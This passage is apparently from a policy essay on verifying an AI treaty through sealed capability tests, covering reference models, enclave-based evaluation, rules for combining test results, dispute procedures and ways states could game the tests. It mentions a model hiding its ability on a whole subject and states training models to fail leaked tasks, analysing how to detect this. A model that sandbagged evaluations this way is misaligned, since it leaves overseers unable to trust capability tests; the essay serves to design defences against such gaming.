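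Finding 29 dangerous models would be hard. If A supplied one of its own, it would admit to having trained what the treaty forbids. If the states made one by training an existing model on weapons material, they would create the danger they want to prevent. A model that had triggered a halt could go into escrow and serve as a reference later, but no such models exist at the start. Models with a planted harmless skill could test only how well the examiners elicit skills.

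Even if the states had a candidate reference model, they would have to agree that it was dangerous. They would need evidence other than the sealed tests, such as a trial with several hundred people. Without it, the model would be as unverified as a reference warhead that the host had chosen. The supplier could also cheat. If A supplied reference models for its own test, it could train them on the tasks to make a weak test look sensitive, and if B supplied them, it could train them to do badly to make a good test look weak. Each state should therefore supply some of the models and commit to them before anybody writes the tasks.

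Harmless reference models are much easier to find, because many small public models plainly cannot help with a weapon. But these are too easy to identify as harmless. Strong models that are good at science but still cannot give serious help are more informative, though the states might disagree about those too. In the first years, reference models could therefore catch a test that flags almost everything, but they would provide little evidence about how many dangerous models it misses.

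| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | Missing subjects, unfair tasks, wrong answers | Faults that experts overlook | The rival's experts learn every task |
| Random opening | Faults that affect many tasks | Missing subjects and rare faults | The opened tasks are used up |
| Reference models | Tests that flag the wrong models | The cause of the error | Many models whose capability both sides accept |

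A reasonable combination would be to open 30 tasks, run whatever reference models the states can agree on, and let the panel read the remaining tasks only after they are retired. The panel would be late to notice if the tests left out a subject, but neither state would have to show its rival a test that is still in use.

### Running both tests on both states' models

The organisations in the double-blind pilots have already practised this step, including approving partly redacted code. In a treaty round, enclaves would run both tests on both states' models under the same rules.

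The tested state may worry that its rival's hidden questions are designed to extract secrets from the model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something very small, such as pass or fail, and approving only a program that can question the model but not read individual weights. The enclave could encrypt the model's full answers with a new key and split that key in the same way, so that the states can decrypt the answers together if they dispute a low score.

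If the states cannot agree on whose chips to trust, they could use secure multi-party computation, in which their computers exchange messages that look random and each side learns only the result. Rajore and colleagues measured both approaches on Llama2-7B, a small public model. The enclave added about 1% to the running time. Multi-party computation took about 12 seconds per test item instead of 0.05 seconds, so the 5,153 items in their benchmark would need nearly 18 hours and about 200 terabytes of communication.

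That might be tolerable for a small model and short answers. But the most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the protocol, which rivals cannot take for granted, and both sides must know the model's architecture. For the largest models and long agent tasks, enclaves are more realistic.

### Combining two results

The states need a rule for combining two test results into one finding. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either test triggers a halt, a capable model goes undetected only when both tests miss it. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the combined sensitivity is 0.96. But a harmless model is cleared only when neither test flags it, so the specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a halt requires both flags, the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the specificity is 1 − 0.1 ×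 0.1 = 0.99.

A third test would allow a majority rule. The table compares the options, again with a starting probability of 0.2 that the model is capable.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability of capability without a trigger | Probability of capability after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.67 |
| Either of two triggers | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.56 |
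| Both of two required | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.94 |
| Two of three required | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.026 | 0.89 |

Correlated errors make the second test less useful. If both tests always made the same mistakes, every rule would have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the second test would add nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the either-test rule has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.81 when the errors are independent. The rule that requires both flags has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.95.

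Some correlation between the two tests' errors is almost certain. Both teams work from the same definition, so they will overlook the same things, and they may use the same software or read the same research. A model that hides its ability in the whole subject will do so on both tests. The teams can reduce the correlation by working separately and using different kinds of task, but nobody can measure what remains without a good supply of reference models.

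The calculation also assumes that A has not prepared its model for A's own test. If A has, that test never flags the model, so the rule that requires both flags would never halt A. This is a strong reason to reject that rule. The either-test rule would still halt 80% of A's capable models, because B's test would flag that share on its own.

As a possible compromise, a flag from either test could pause training for a limited time, and the result of a third test would determine whether the halt becomes permanent. With independent errors, the two tests would disagree about 21% of the time, and the model would be capable in about three of ten such cases. If A had prepared its model for its own test, the sensitivity would fall to 0.64, because B's test and the third one would both have to flag the model. B might accept that in return for far fewer false alarms about its own models. Experts from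 countries that both states trust could write the third test, as long as they did not borrow tasks from either side.

### Disputes, revision and expiry

The states should settle the rules for disputes before either has a result to defend. A state could object to a task only if it names the fault, and only before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a state whose model was flagged would object to whichever tasks the model had solved. After the scores are released, a state could still object that something went wrong during the run, and the mixed panel would then open the relevant answers.

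Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could escalate their response to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand a temporary shutdown of the state's AI computing. Baker and colleagues also recommend considering partial penalties, so that a state cannot get away with a series of ambiguous violations. Two rivals would need a deadline for each step, such as 14 days to clarify and 30 to investigate, and a rule for when the panel is evenly split. The simplest rule is that the result stands, because both states accepted the test before they knew the scores.

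Cruz and Aji propose a fixed rule for faults in the scoring, under which the organisers disclose the error, correct the program and rerun every model. The treaty could adopt this rule and include the reference models in the rerun, so that the states can reset the threshold. Correcting a test can greatly change how models compare. Cruz and Aji cite two models that made equally many errors on the original GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but on a cleaned-up version one made eight times as many as the other.

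Tasks also need an expiry date, because the chance of a leak grows with every use. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an exam called PeerBench that retires a fixed share of its questions each round and may publish them afterwards. The states could retire 34 of the 170 remaining tasks each round. They could not publish the dangerous ones, but the panel could read them. After five rounds the panel would have read the whole original test, so anyone who wrote a poor task could expect the rival to find out.

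Replacing tasks gradually also helps detect leaks. Cruz and Aji describe GSM1k, a fresh set of problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some models did up to 13% worse, apparently because they had trained on the older problems. Under a treaty, the states would look for the reverse, a model that does better on the new tasks. If A's model solved 30% of 136 old tasks but 50% of 34 new ones, A might have trained it to fail tasks that had leaked. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. The new tasks might be easier, so the states should check whether reference models that have seen neither set show the same gap.

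Results should expire too, because models change and harnesses improve. The states could repeat the test whenever a model's weights change and at least every six months, using the best harness available at the time. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend setting cautious thresholds where precise ones are impossible, and reassessing them periodically.

### Writing a weak test

The procedure is useful only if it still works when a state follows the rules but tries to defeat their purpose. A could fill its test with tasks that even a dangerous model would fail. Suppose this lowers the sensitivity of A's test to 0.3, with a specificity of 0.99, while B's test keeps a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The combined sensitivity would be only 0.24 if a halt required both flags, but it is 0.86 when either flag is enough, so the either-flag rule largely defeats the strategy. Opening tasks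 at random may also expose absurd ones, and the panel will eventually read every task.

The procedure offers much less protection if both states want weak tests, as they may when both have models close to the threshold and neither is eager for a halt. Two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.3, would catch only about half of capable models even under the either-test rule. Neither state would complain, and every attestation would be genuine. A third test by outside experts would help, but both states would have to agree to it.

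### Writing a test that halts only the rival

A could also look for tasks that B's models solve and its own do not. Wohnig and colleagues show that selecting tasks this way can badly mislead. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of all possible tasks. On a test containing only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero.

Keeping B's model secret from A is a partial defence against tailored tests. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) considers how a buyer can test a machine-learning model before paying for it. In its scheme, the buyer can write a hard test but cannot tailor it to fail a specific offer. The paper leaves open how to ensure that a test is truthful. Under the treaty, A commits to its tasks without access to B's secret model. But A can study the public models of B's companies, which may have similar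 strengths, for example in a particular language or with particular tools. A can also train its own model to fail its own test.

Running both tests on both states' models can reveal the pattern. The following scores are invented.

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 10% | 45% |
| B's model | 50% | 45% |

The models do equally well on B's test but very differently on A's. A may have chosen tasks that suit B's model or prepared its own model to fail, and B can demand an explanation without knowing which. But an honest difference between the models could produce the same pattern, so it should lead to an investigation, not an automatic penalty. Strong reference models from both countries would help distinguish manipulation from an honest difference. To compare the results this way, the states have to release four scores instead of four verdicts, which reveals only slightly more.

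### Learning about weapons from the rival's tasks

A state could also take part mainly to find out what the other knows. The split keys and the small output protect the tasks during the run. The checks are the greater risk, because random opening reveals 30 tasks and a panel reveals everything. Even a question without its answer can show which problems the rival thinks are worth solving. Harmless proxy tasks and a rule that task authors may use only published science limit the damage. Delaying the panel until the tasks are retired gives the information time to lose value.

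These protections reduce what the test can measure. B's weapons scientists may know exactly at which step most attempts fail. A task about that step would be the best test of whether a model gives serious help, but it is also the task B would least like A to read. If B leaves it out, no check will show that B did so on purpose, because the rest of the test can be sound. B can still use the task privately on its own models, but A will get no benefit from it, and A's models will never be tested on it.
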